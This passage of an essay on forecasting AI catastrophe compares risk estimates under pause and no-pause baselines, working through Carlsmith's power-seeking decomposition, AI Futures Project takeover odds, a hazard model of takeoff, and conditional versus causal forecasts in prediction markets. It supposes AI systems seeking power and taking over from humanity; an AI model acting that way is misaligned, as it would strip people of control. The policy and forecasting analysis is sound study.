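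The inequality used for the Harvard survey also limits how far above 10% Ord's estimate for business as usual could have been. If he had put the chance of a serious response at 50%, that estimate could have been at most 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. If he had put the chance at 80%, it could have been as high as 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. Readers can't narrow this down without his own probability for a response.

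Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the risk up to 2070 into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
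| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

None of the steps assumes a particular policy. A ban on deployment would mainly lower the probability of the fourth step, since systems that nobody deploys can't do the damage it describes, and an effective emergency response would lower the probability of the fifth. If we assume that such AI will be feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's original numbers imply a risk of 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%. We can't calculate a no-pause figure the same way, because he didn't say how much of his doubt at each step came from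 the possibility of a pause.

### Comparing two headline numbers

Popular lists of risk estimates usually leave out these details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a list ranging from under 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It also warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe, and that the numbers depend heavily on assumptions about how institutions respond. LeCun and Yampolskiy would surely disagree however "doom" was defined, but different definitions could account for the whole difference between estimates of 10% and 20%.

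| Forecast | Stated condition | Can it include a pause? | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | No new AI-specific mitigation | Only if existing practice requires it | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | To September 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, pragmatic mitigations | Cost-effective efforts to reduce risk | Unclear | Same | To September 2030 | Mean 12% |
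| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | None | Yes | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No end date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Kestin and Soares, before the talk | Companies largely unimpeded from outside | Only a voluntary one | Same as AI Impacts | No end date | Median 40–60% |
| LEAP | None in the reported result | Yes | Panelists call AI progress "rapid" | By 2030 | 23% of panelists |
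| AI Futures Project's timeline updates | Progress as fast as technically feasible | No | AI reaches certain capabilities | Varies | Dates, not risks |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | The default trajectory | No | Human extinction | Coming years and decades | "Unacceptably high", no number |
| Özcan and colleagues | Different for each scenario | In some scenarios | Several | Into the early 2030s | No probabilities |
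| Ord | None, but expects a response | Yes | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith | None | Yes | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |

The means of 21.5% in the Delphi study and 18.3% in the AI Impacts survey can't be compared, even though they are close. To see why, suppose one researcher took part in both and gave exactly those answers. Suppose also that all the extinction risk she sees comes from dangerous capabilities, and that one in 50 of the catastrophes in the Delphi study would be bad enough to count in the AI Impacts survey.

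Under business as usual, her chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by September 2030 is 0.215 / 50, or 0.43%. With pragmatic mitigations, the Delphi figure falls to 12% and hers to 0.24%. If she thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and that nothing else can happen, her overall figure for the period is about 0.34%:

0.5 × 0.43% + 0.5 × 0.24% ≈ 0.34%

The AI Impacts question has no end date, so the other 18 percentage points of her answer must refer to events after September 2030. Her two headline numbers differ by only about three points, but the first mostly covers disasters in the next few years that humanity would survive, while the second mostly covers what happens later.

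Comparing different people's headline numbers can even rank the people in the wrong order. A colleague who expects slow progress but thinks alignment is nearly hopeless might answer 5% in the Delphi study and 60% in the AI Impacts survey. If a newspaper printed his 5% next to her 18.3%, he would look more optimistic, although he thinks extinction or permanent disempowerment is more than three times as likely as she does.

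## How much does the baseline change the risk estimate?

Published forecasts differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show how much the baseline alone matters. Its effect is easier to see when one forecaster changes only her policy assumptions and keeps her other beliefs fixed. The AI Futures Project has published numbers that allow this comparison, because its researchers have considered both a race to superintelligence and an agreement to avoid one.

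*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes the agreement, in which America and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Hamamoto's guide for business readers, *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), goes through the plan year by year. The two countries make their deal in 2029 and stop all new training while inspectors locate the world's AI chips. Research resumes in 2030, slowly and in public. In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, companies again stop improving their systems, and researchers spend the next five years learning how to make stronger systems safe.

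The AI Futures Project recommends this agreement but doesn't expect governments to adopt it. According to Hamamoto, the five authors who gave odds put the chance of something like it at 3% to 15%. All five thought a race at nearly full speed was the most likely course and gave it a 25% to 50% chance.

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed rules that the United States could adopt without waiting for China. One is a safety-case regime in which the government caps each company's assessed risk. To show how a government might set the cap, the team made up an example. Its imaginary assessors estimate that companies going at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during this period at 75%, and think a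 safety-case regime could cut it to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

The team chose these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The numbers are still useful for testing a baseline because they describe the same dangerous period and the same outcome.

The team also expressed the 40% as an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. The two figures roughly agree if the takeoff still lasts 18 months, since a 1% risk compounds to about 42% over 54 company-months. If the regime stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the same monthly risk would compound to about 60%, and the average would have to be just under 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. Readers therefore can't infer much about the overall risk from a monthly cap unless the forecaster also states how long the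 period will last.

### One forecaster, three answers

Suppose a forecaster accepts the 75% and the 40%, and thinks the risk would be 15% under an international agreement. The 15% is invented for this illustration, and so are the probabilities she gives to the three courses of events:

| Course of events | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agreement | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
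| Safety-case regime | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Full speed | 60% | 75% | 45% |

The contributions add up to an all-things-considered risk of 58.5%. To find the risk without an agreement, she leaves out the first row and divides by the 90% of futures that remain:

(0.12 + 0.45) / 0.90 ≈ 0.633

If someone asks her for the risk at full speed, she answers 75%. She could honestly describe both 63.3% and 75% as the risk with "no pause", because a safety-case regime can slow companies down without stopping them. A reader who took 63.3% as her estimate for full speed would underestimate the risk by almost 12 percentage points.

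Leaving out the agreement raises her estimate by only about five points, because she thinks an agreement is unlikely. Leaving out the safety-case regime as well raises it much more. Other weights give different gaps:

| Agreement | Safety-case regime | Full speed | All things considered | Without an agreement | At full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 58.5% | 63.3% | 75% |
| 3% | 7% | 90% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 75% |
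| 30% | 30% | 40% | 46.5% | 60.0% | 75% |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 48.0% | 51.7% | 75% |

The choice of baseline matters little to a forecaster who is nearly sure that nothing will slow the companies down, because all three estimates are close to 75%. But if she thinks a safety-case regime is twice as likely as full speed, her "no-pause" risk could be 52% or 75%, depending on the baseline.

The invented 15% is also more optimistic than *AI 2040*. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* puts the chance of avoiding a takeover under its plan at 70% to 81%, which leaves a risk of 19% to 30%. Using 30% would raise the all-things-considered figure in the first row from 58.5% to 60%. The other two answers would stay the same because neither includes the agreement.

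### The authors' own numbers

Lifland compared several courses of action in a supplement to the scenario. The table gives his estimates as Hamamoto reports them, turned from chances of avoiding a takeover into risks, along with the range of odds that the five authors gave each course:

| Course of events | Authors' odds | Lifland's risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 28% |
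| United States sabotages China's programme and spends the lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| Domestic regulation slows American companies | 8–25% | 55% |
| Leading company slows down on its own | 10–20% | 60% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 75% |

The midpoints of the odds add up to 89.5%. The rest covers other possibilities, including an indefinite halt, for which the comparison gives no risk estimate. Weighting Lifland's risk estimates by the midpoints gives an average risk of about 61% across all five courses and 65% without the international slowdown.

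This calculation is rough because it applies one person's risks to a blend of five people's odds, and Lifland isn't confident in the precise values. Hamamoto's article is also a second-hand account written with the help of AI, although he has since checked it against the original and corrected several mistakes. Still, the result is close to the invented example. The no-pause risk is about 65% if a pause requires governments to stop every leading developer, and 75% if a slowdown at one company counts as a pause, because then only the race remains.

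The authors disagree with one another by more than that. Under looser assumptions about how each plan goes, Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover in a race, while Greenblatt gives 55%. Their estimates of takeover risk for the same baseline are therefore 90% and 45%.

The choice of outcome can change the risk estimate even more than the baseline does. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says the AI Futures Project puts the chance that misaligned AI drives humanity extinct at between 10% and 30%. This is compatible with a 75% risk of takeover in a race, because people could permanently lose control of the world without all dying. The project acknowledges that even takeover is hard to define. An assessor could count it from the day a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centres, or only once more than a billion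 people are dead.

### How a model arrives at 75%

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned the worked example into a mathematical model. Gan treats the danger as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already.

Gan calls the danger of having a powerful system at all "state hazard". Such a system might act against its developers' intentions on any day it is running, so this danger grows with the number of months people keep it. "Step hazard" is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability developers add, however long they take. If they advance at half the speed, they spend twice as many months exposed to state hazard but face the same total step hazard.

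Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces both dangers for every later system. Gan combines them like this:

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

λ is the hazard in a given month, h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability, v is the capability that developers add per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k depend on how capable the system is. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level adds about 1.03, which cuts the hazard to 36% of what it would otherwise have been.

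Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is lower than 12% because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none happened earlier. When H is ln 4, or about 1.39, e^(−H) is one quarter and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

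Gan scaled the hazards to produce the 75%, so the model doesn't confirm it. He also set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would reduce the risk to 40%. Among other things, he assumed that state and step hazard contribute equally and that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the climb in capability, which at full speed takes only the last three of the 18 months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

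### A lower risk at full speed

Gan treats 75% as the top of a range for the full-speed risk and also considers 25%. A forecaster who switches to 25% should also revise her other estimates of 40% and 15%. Otherwise a safety-case regime, at 40%, would look more dangerous than having no rules at all.

Cumulative hazards give her a consistent way to lower all three. A 25% risk corresponds to an H of about 0.29, roughly a fifth of the original 1.39. Reducing the other two hazards in the same proportion gives a risk of 10% under a safety-case regime and 3.3% under an agreement. The four sets of weights then give:

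| Agreement | Safety-case regime | Full speed | All things considered | Without an agreement | At full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 18.3% | 20.0% | 25% |
| 3% | 7% | 90% | 23.3% | 23.9% | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 14.0% | 18.6% | 25% |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 25% |

The gaps are smaller in percentage points but not in proportion. With the original weights, the all-things-considered risk is 73% of the full-speed risk here, compared with 78% in the first calculation. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 25% therefore has as much reason to state their baseline as someone who puts it at 75%.

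Scaling every hazard by the same factor is an assumption. A forecaster may think the full-speed risk is low because developers will easily fix problems as they arise. Rules might then add little, so she should lower the full-speed figure more than the others, which would further shrink the gaps between her three answers.

### When a pause lowers the risk

All these calculations assume that restraint makes catastrophe less likely. In Gan's model, whether it does depends on when the pause comes and what researchers do during it. The risks below follow from his equations and fitted values. They start from a full-speed risk of 75% and assume for now that companies gain no computing power during the pause.

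| Pause | At the start of the takeoff | Halfway up in capability |
|---|---|---|
| One year, usual safety research | 40% | 67% |
| Two years, usual safety research | 18% | 64% |
| One year, with the chips used to improve AI moved to safety research | 15% | 51% |
| One year, if safety research has no effect | 76% | 87% |

An early pause works well in this model because the systems are still fairly safe to keep and what developers learn during the pause makes all later development safer. Halfway up the capability range, developers have already been through a quarter of the danger with less protection, and keeping their current system is risky. A second year of pausing at that point removes only slightly more danger than it adds.

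The AI Futures Project prefers a late slowdown because, its researchers argue, moving too fast is most dangerous near the end, when smarter AI systems could also help with alignment and governance. Gan's fitted scenario leaves out that help because it holds the productivity of safety research constant. A one-year pause at the halfway point would match the early one only if research during the pause were about four times as productive. That could happen if the systems are very capable and researchers can trust their work, but this is a strong assumption about systems that may be misaligned.

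If safety research achieves nothing, a pause makes things slightly worse when it comes early and considerably worse when it comes late, because people then spend another year living with a dangerous system and learn nothing that makes the next one safer. Few supporters or critics of a pause would say that safety research is useless, but they can disagree widely about how useful it is, with no measurement to support their views.

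### Why a pause might save less

A pause may also leave companies with more chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a one-year pause. In his model, this doubles the speed of research. If companies resumed with their usual share of chips, a takeoff that would have taken 18 months would take about 11, so the pause would delay its end by only about five months. By the same equations, an early one-year pause would reduce the risk from 75% to about 52%, instead of to 40%.

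Companies could avoid this by resuming with a smaller share of their chips, if governments could force them to. The danger is greatest when an agreement suddenly collapses and nobody is left to enforce a limit. The AI Futures Project calls the spare chips "dry tinder". In its scenario, America and China build new data centres where the other side could destroy them if the deal broke down.

A rival can also catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The assessors in the worked example assumed that the United States would stay ahead, so their 40% depends on this lead.

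In Gan's calibration, a monthly cap on risk in the leading country makes a catastrophe there less likely but a catastrophe somewhere in the world more likely. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, which gives a rival that is still racing time to catch up when systems are most dangerous. Limits on the computing power used for research spread the delay more evenly and avoid some of this problem.

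The AI Futures Project accepts that China might not slow down, but it argues that racing doesn't keep advanced AI from China. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China might steal the strongest ones soon after they're built. Going more slowly while improving security could leave America with a larger lead when systems become superhuman. Which side is right depends heavily on how quickly companies can secure their models and how much of China's progress would continue without American work to learn from.

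Pausing can also slow safety research. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* expresses some sympathy for an indefinite halt but raises the concern that alignment researchers would have less to work with while capabilities stood still. If the halt then collapsed, the race would resume with less safety progress than its own plan would have produced. A government ban on deploying new models could cause the same problem, because developers would see fewer of the mistakes that appear only when many people use a system. This objection is weaker against a short pause, during which researchers can still study existing models.

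Long agreements are hard to keep. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, though the START treaties between America and Russia held for decades before expiring in 2026. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay and helped write the scenario, also expects better chips and algorithms to make secret training easier over time. He adds that people would remain at risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that safe AI might help prevent. Those dangers matter when deciding how long to wait, but a forecast of AI catastrophe doesn't include them.

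### The case for a short, early pause

Most of these objections apply more strongly to a ten-year pause than to a two-year one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. It also concedes that the trade-offs are real, and that people may learn things about alignment or politics that count against the kinds of restraint available.

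Gan's model gives some support for a short, early pause. A two-year pause at the start of the takeoff reduces the risk from 75% to 18% if companies gain no chips or agree not to use the extra ones for faster progress. Even if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, a one-year pause would lower the risk to about 57%.

The United States probably couldn't pause alone for two years, since China would need only one year to catch up. An agreement might last just long enough. Gan models one in which each country watches for secret progress by the other. As computing power grows, a cheating country can catch up faster. A rival that needed 12 months at the start would need less than six months after two years. Each country then has to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating, until the agreement costs more than it is worth.

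In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months, slightly longer than a two-year pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the original 19 months to almost 32. These durations depend on assumed national interests and costs, so they are no more reliable than the 75%. But they suggest that the five-year pause in *AI 2040* would need much cheaper monitoring, stronger commitments or slower growth in computing power.

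The extra chips could also make a delay safer. Gan examines a policy in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path up to a year late. By then it has four times as many chips, so it needs only one eighth of them, instead of half, to keep to the original pace, and it can use the freed chips for more safety research. In his scenario, this reduces the risk to 8% even if safety research is less productive than his fitted estimate.

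Under this policy, customers lose all the value they would have received from the company's AI in the first two years and 13% of the value over five years. The policy also relies on safety research being reasonably productive. If research is less than about 57% as productive as the fitted estimate, no policy in Gan's scenario can keep the monthly hazard under his cap without delaying development by more than a year. A government would have to choose its rules before anyone knew whether research was that productive.

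How much the baseline matters also depends on the forecaster's view of these arguments. Suppose she keeps the original weights of 10%, 30% and 60% and the full-speed risk of 75%, but thinks restraint achieves little. If she puts the risk at 60% under an agreement and 65% under a safety-case regime, her estimates are 70.5% all things considered, 71.7% without an agreement and 75% at full speed, so confusing them would mislead readers only slightly. If she instead thinks a safety-case regime would reduce the risk to 40% but an international agreement would raise it to 80%, her "no-pause" forecast, for a world without an agreement, is 63.3%, which is lower than her all-things-considered forecast of 65%.

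## Does the gap between the two forecasts show what a pause would achieve?

A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 65% without a pause and 25% with one may think a pause would lower the risk by only 20 percentage points, half the 40-point gap between her forecasts. Each forecast is what she would expect after learning whether a pause had happened, and she would infer much else about the world from that news.

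For example, governments are more likely to pause AI after a frightening accident, or if they are unusually competent and already cooperate well. An accident could also make companies more careful, and competent governments would probably regulate AI better even without a pause. Futures with a pause may therefore be safer partly for reasons other than the pause itself.

The absence of a pause is also evidence about the level of risk. It could mean that no convincing warning came, or that one came and institutions failed to act on it, both of which would be bad signs. But it could also mean that progress stalled and there was nothing worth stopping, in which case the risk is low. A no-pause forecast averages over all these possibilities.

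Statisticians distinguish the conditional forecast P(C | pause) from P(C | do(pause)), the probability of catastrophe if someone makes a pause happen without changing anything that came before. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, uses a medical example to show that the two can differ a lot. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner, and are less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death only a little, if at all.

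### A pause that follows a warning

Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a clear warning, such as a serious AI accident that people manage to contain. Her other estimates depend on whether it comes:

| Case | Probability | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warning | 30% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| No clear warning | 70% | 5% | 50% | 70% |

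In both cases a pause lowers the risk by 20 points. To get her conditional forecasts, she first works out how likely each combination is. A warning followed by a pause has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and a pause without a warning has a probability of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so the chance of a pause is 0.215. The same method gives 0.12 for a warning without a pause and 0.665 for neither. Her forecasts are then:

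P(C | pause) = (0.18 × 0.20 + 0.035 × 0.50) / 0.215 ≈ 0.25

P(C | no pause) = (0.12 × 0.40 + 0.665 × 0.70) / 0.785 ≈ 0.65

The gap is about 40 points, and the pause accounts for only half of it. The other 20 points come from warnings, which lower the risk by 30 points whether or not a pause follows. A warning came first in 84% of the futures with a pause but in only 15% of those without one.

To find the effect of the pause alone, she has to give the two cases the same weights in both calculations, namely their original probabilities of 30% and 70%:

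P(C | do(pause)) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.41

P(C | do(no pause)) = 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.61

The difference is now 20 points. Guaranteeing a pause would lower the forecaster's overall risk estimate by about 16 points, from 56.7% to 41%, because that estimate already includes a 21.5% chance of a pause. Someone who misread her conditional forecast would expect the risk to fall to 25%.

The same problem can hide the benefit of a pause. Suppose a warning is mostly evidence that AI is harder to control than people thought. If there is a warning, the forecaster now puts the risk at 50% with a pause and 70% without one. If there is no warning, she puts it at 20% with a pause and 40% without one. Her overall forecasts, one given a pause and one given no pause, both come out at about 45%. A pause would still lower the risk by 20 points with or without a warning, but a reader who compared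 the two overall forecasts would think it useless.

Adjusting for warnings is enough only if nothing else affects both the chance of a pause and the risk. In practice, the forecaster would also have to adjust for how competent governments are and how fast AI is progressing. But she shouldn't hold fixed anything that the pause changes, such as how much safety research people finish before superintelligence, because that would remove part of the effect she wants to measure. Dynomight warns in the 2022 essay *Prediction market does not imply causation* that telling these two kinds of factor apart is usually hard and sometimes impossible.

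A pause may also work better after a disaster, because governments that have just seen one will probably enforce a halt more strictly than governments persuaded by argument. If a pause lowered the risk by 30 points after a disaster and only 5 points otherwise, its average effect would be 12.5 points. The effect would average about 26 points in the futures where a pause happens anyway, and about 9 in the futures where it doesn't. The 9-point figure is the most relevant one for a campaigner trying to bring about a pause that would not otherwise happen.

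### What "condition on" means

People who know the mathematics can still misunderstand each other about this. In an online discussion of *AI 2027*, a commentator on the scenario said that humanity would probably be safe if it reached 2050 without a disaster or handing the planet over to AI. The commentator didn't expect researchers to have solved alignment by then, and thought that if humanity got that far, it would probably be because people had recognised the danger and slowed AI down.

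A commenter objected that if there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2050 without a pause, then once we condition on AGI arriving later, most of the remaining probability surely isn't "due to" a pause. The writer found this use of "condition on" confusing and suspected that the commenter meant to ask how the chance of a pause affects the chance of reaching 2050 without AGI.

To answer that question, the writer supposed that a pause would cut the chance of AGI before 2050 from 80% to 30%. If p is the probability of a pause, then:

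P(no AGI before 2050) = 0.20 + 0.50p

The writer concluded that most of this probability comes from pausing if p is above 40%. If p is exactly 40%, the total is also 40%, and the pause adds half of it.

Conditioning in the technical sense gives a different answer. With p at 40%, there is a 28% chance of a pause and no AGI by 2050, and a 12% chance of neither a pause nor AGI. Someone who knew only that AGI had not arrived by 2050 should be 70% confident that there had been a pause. But in some of the futures with a pause, AGI would not have arrived by 2050 anyway, so the pause made the difference in only 50% of the futures without AGI.

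The commenter put the chance of a coordinated pause lasting more than three decades at about 3%, which makes slow progress the likelier explanation on either reading. The writer replied that people generally shouldn't put probabilities on things they can decide, such as their own divorce, and should believe in pausing instead. The commenter said they could still estimate the chance of a pause if a bus hit them tomorrow, and put that at about 3% too. But they agreed that the chance would be close to zero if everyone who reasoned as they did stopped trying. A forecast of a pause already includes what people are expected to do to bring it about, so it is a poor guide to whether their efforts matter.

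### Betting on decisions

The writer had also cited a prediction market to support an early date for AGI, then withdrew the claim, partly because no market estimated the probability without a pause. Conditional markets can estimate such probabilities. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. A conditional market works the same way, except that the organisers cancel all trades and return the money unless a stated condition is met.

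The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets to choose between policies. He writes in *My Best Idea* (2026) that he first posted the idea of "decision markets" on 25 April 1996, and that organisations have begun to try them only in the last few years. In the version for governments, which he calls futarchy, voters and their representatives would decide what counts as national welfare, and traders would bet on which policies will raise it. His summary, *Futarchy*, describes comparing expected welfare if a government adopts a policy with expected welfare if it doesn't.

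A decision market on AI could compare the chance of a serious accident if governments pause with the chance if they don't. (Traders couldn't usefully bet on extinction, because no one would survive to collect.) But the gap between the two prices would have the same problem as the forecaster's 40-point gap, even if every trader were rational.

In 2022, people used internet points to bet on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. According to Dynomight, the prices implied an 18% chance with a no-fly zone and 5.4% without. Traders may have thought that clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft would escalate. They may also have thought that only unusually aggressive leaders would declare a no-fly zone, and that such leaders would take other dangerous steps too. We can't tell from the prices how much each reason mattered.

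*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, describes the same problem in an imagined American election held under the threat of a North Korean nuclear strike. Traders believe that the winner will make no difference to whether the strike happens, yet the prices conditional on each candidate winning differ, so a society run by futarchy makes the wrong decision.

### How serious is the flaw?

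Hanson accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ and calls the problem decision selection bias. His blog post *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a board that knows more than the market about what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive. Traders know the board will dismiss the executive only if its private information favours dismissal, and they set their prices accordingly. The resulting prices favour keeping the executive, even though the traders' own information favours dismissal. Hanson built this example as a worst case, and after trying many other patterns he considers the problem rare.

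Dynomight thinks the problem is much more serious and doubts that letting the market decide would help. In Dynomight's thought experiment, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. People trade contracts on both coins. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for each contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin.

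Coin A is the better choice, but a contract on coin B is worth more. If traders discover before the market closes that B always lands heads, the contract's price rises and its buyers get paid. If they discover that B always lands tails, the price falls and the buyers get their money back. Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this market and arranged to reveal which kind of coin B was a day before the market closed. Traders bid coin B up to about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

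In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that these prices were badly biased, but said this was because new information came out after traders set a price and before the decision was made. He would avoid this by measuring prices just before a decision. Dynomight acknowledged that the prices in Bailey's market were accurate by the time it closed, but described a variant in which the market could close on any day, with or without the revelation. In response, Hanson proposed holding a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options.

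The newsletter mostly sided with Hanson. It compared the coin market to gerrymandering, a real weakness that careful design can limit. It also reported a second experiment, in which Manifold's traders used futarchy to play rock paper scissors against one user and won 4–3. One close match is very little evidence that futarchy works.

Hanson's diagnosis is nearly as discouraging as Dynomight's when applied to a pause in AI development. Traders who bet today on what will happen if governments pause by 2030 are betting long before the accident or test result that might persuade governments to pause. Governments may also have information that traders lack. Hanson recommends letting people with inside information trade, which here would mean letting officials bet on their own governments' decisions about AI.

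A commenter under Dynomight's essay partly defended conditional markets, using the example of a market on cancer treatments. Traders might overprice "cut off the left leg" because they expect a refund unless tests show that it would help. But if the price rose so far that doctors were about to operate, traders who knew better would sell. The commenter concluded that the market might still pick the best option, even though its prices for unlikely options can't be trusted. If so, anyone who thinks a pause is unlikely has particular reason to distrust the price that assumes one.

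Another critic argues that market prices can mislead even when they alone determine the decision. Suppose traders believe that a country would build a giant bronze bull only if its economy were strong. Contracts that assume the bull is built will then be worth more, which may get it approved even though it wastes half a billion dollars. It is unclear how often traders would hold such a belief, but the example shows that the bias can arise even without a decision maker who has private information.

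### Deciding at random

If a coin flip decides whether a policy goes ahead, traders can't infer anything about warnings or politicians from the decision. Dynomight proposed taking bets on a policy's outcome and then rolling a 20-sided die. On 19 of the numbers, the organisers refund every bet and the decision maker does as she likes, including following the market. On the remaining number, the bets stand and a coin flip decides. Traders then have to predict the effect of the policy, because they make or lose money only when the coin has decided.

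Hanson suggested that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. A commenter on *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the bets would have to be limited to those random decisions, and the warning example suggests they would. If a coin flip settled whether to pause in 5% of cases but all bets counted, the gap between the two forecasts would still be almost 39 points, whereas counting only the bets on coin flips would give the correct gap of 20.

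Academic work on decision markets also uses random selection. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast doesn't always reward honest forecasters, while a rule that gives every option some chance of being chosen can do so. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a practical way to choose which scientific studies to repeat. Each study might have a 5% chance of selection, and the organisers would multiply the payoffs for selected studies by 20 to make up for cancelling the bets on the rest. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets without such a rule, a fully informed trader can profit by causing a worse option to win.

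Random decisions can do serious harm when the stakes are high, so *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes making only 0.1% of decisions at random. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an option by what choosing it would indicate.) A market that would normally need a $10,000 subsidy to attract traders would then need $10 million, although the sponsor would get it back 99.9% of the time. The post argues that insurers could cover this for slightly more than $10,000. Commenters replied that money tied up in a market could earn interest elsewhere, and that someone using false prices to sway the decision would rarely lose money by doing so. One suggested running 1,000 markets at once and letting traders use the same money in all of them.

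This scheme doesn't help much with an AI pause, because it works only if the decision maker agrees to it. A commenter worried about being sued by Apple pointed out that he couldn't make Apple decide at random. Forecasters have the same problem with the American and Chinese governments, which are very unlikely to set their AI policy at random.

A close vote might be the nearest substitute. Hanson has suggested election markets in which bets count only if the result is almost a tie, so that the winner is nearly random. Traders could bet on what would happen if a legislature narrowly passed or narrowly rejected a pause. But Dynomight notes that a close election result can have effects of its own. A pause that passed by one vote might be weaker or end sooner than one with broad support.

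### Asking for the effect

Forecasters don't need a market to estimate the effect of a pause, but someone has to ask them for it. "How likely is a catastrophe if there is a pause?" leaves them free to imagine the warning that caused it. A better pair of questions would be:

- Suppose that on 1 March 2027 governments order every leading developer to stop training more capable AI systems for two years, and that everything before that date happens as you now expect. How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2050?
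- Suppose that everything before that date is the same, but governments order no such stop then or later. How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2050?

The early date leaves little time for new information to arrive before the decision. For a pause in 2035, the questioner should ask separately about futures with and without a clear warning, then combine the answers using the same weights for both forecasts. Without the words "or later", the second question would allow a pause in 2028, and the difference between the answers would be the effect of pausing now instead of perhaps pausing later.

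The first question assumes that governments order a stop, but not that the stop succeeds, so forecasters should allow for cheating, an early collapse and anything else that might follow the order. Asking about a successful stop would bring back the original problem, because pauses are more likely to succeed in futures where governments already trust one another. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* made a similar point about the effect of writing the most highly rated Narnia fan fiction, and suggested asking about the attempt instead.

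Asking the same people for their ordinary conditional forecasts would also help. The forecaster in the warning example would answer 25% and 65%, but 41% and 61% if asked what would happen if someone imposed or prevented a pause. If another forecaster gave the same answers to both pairs of questions, the questioner could ask whether she thought a pause would reveal nothing else about the world or had missed the difference between the questions.

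## When does a baseline go out of date?

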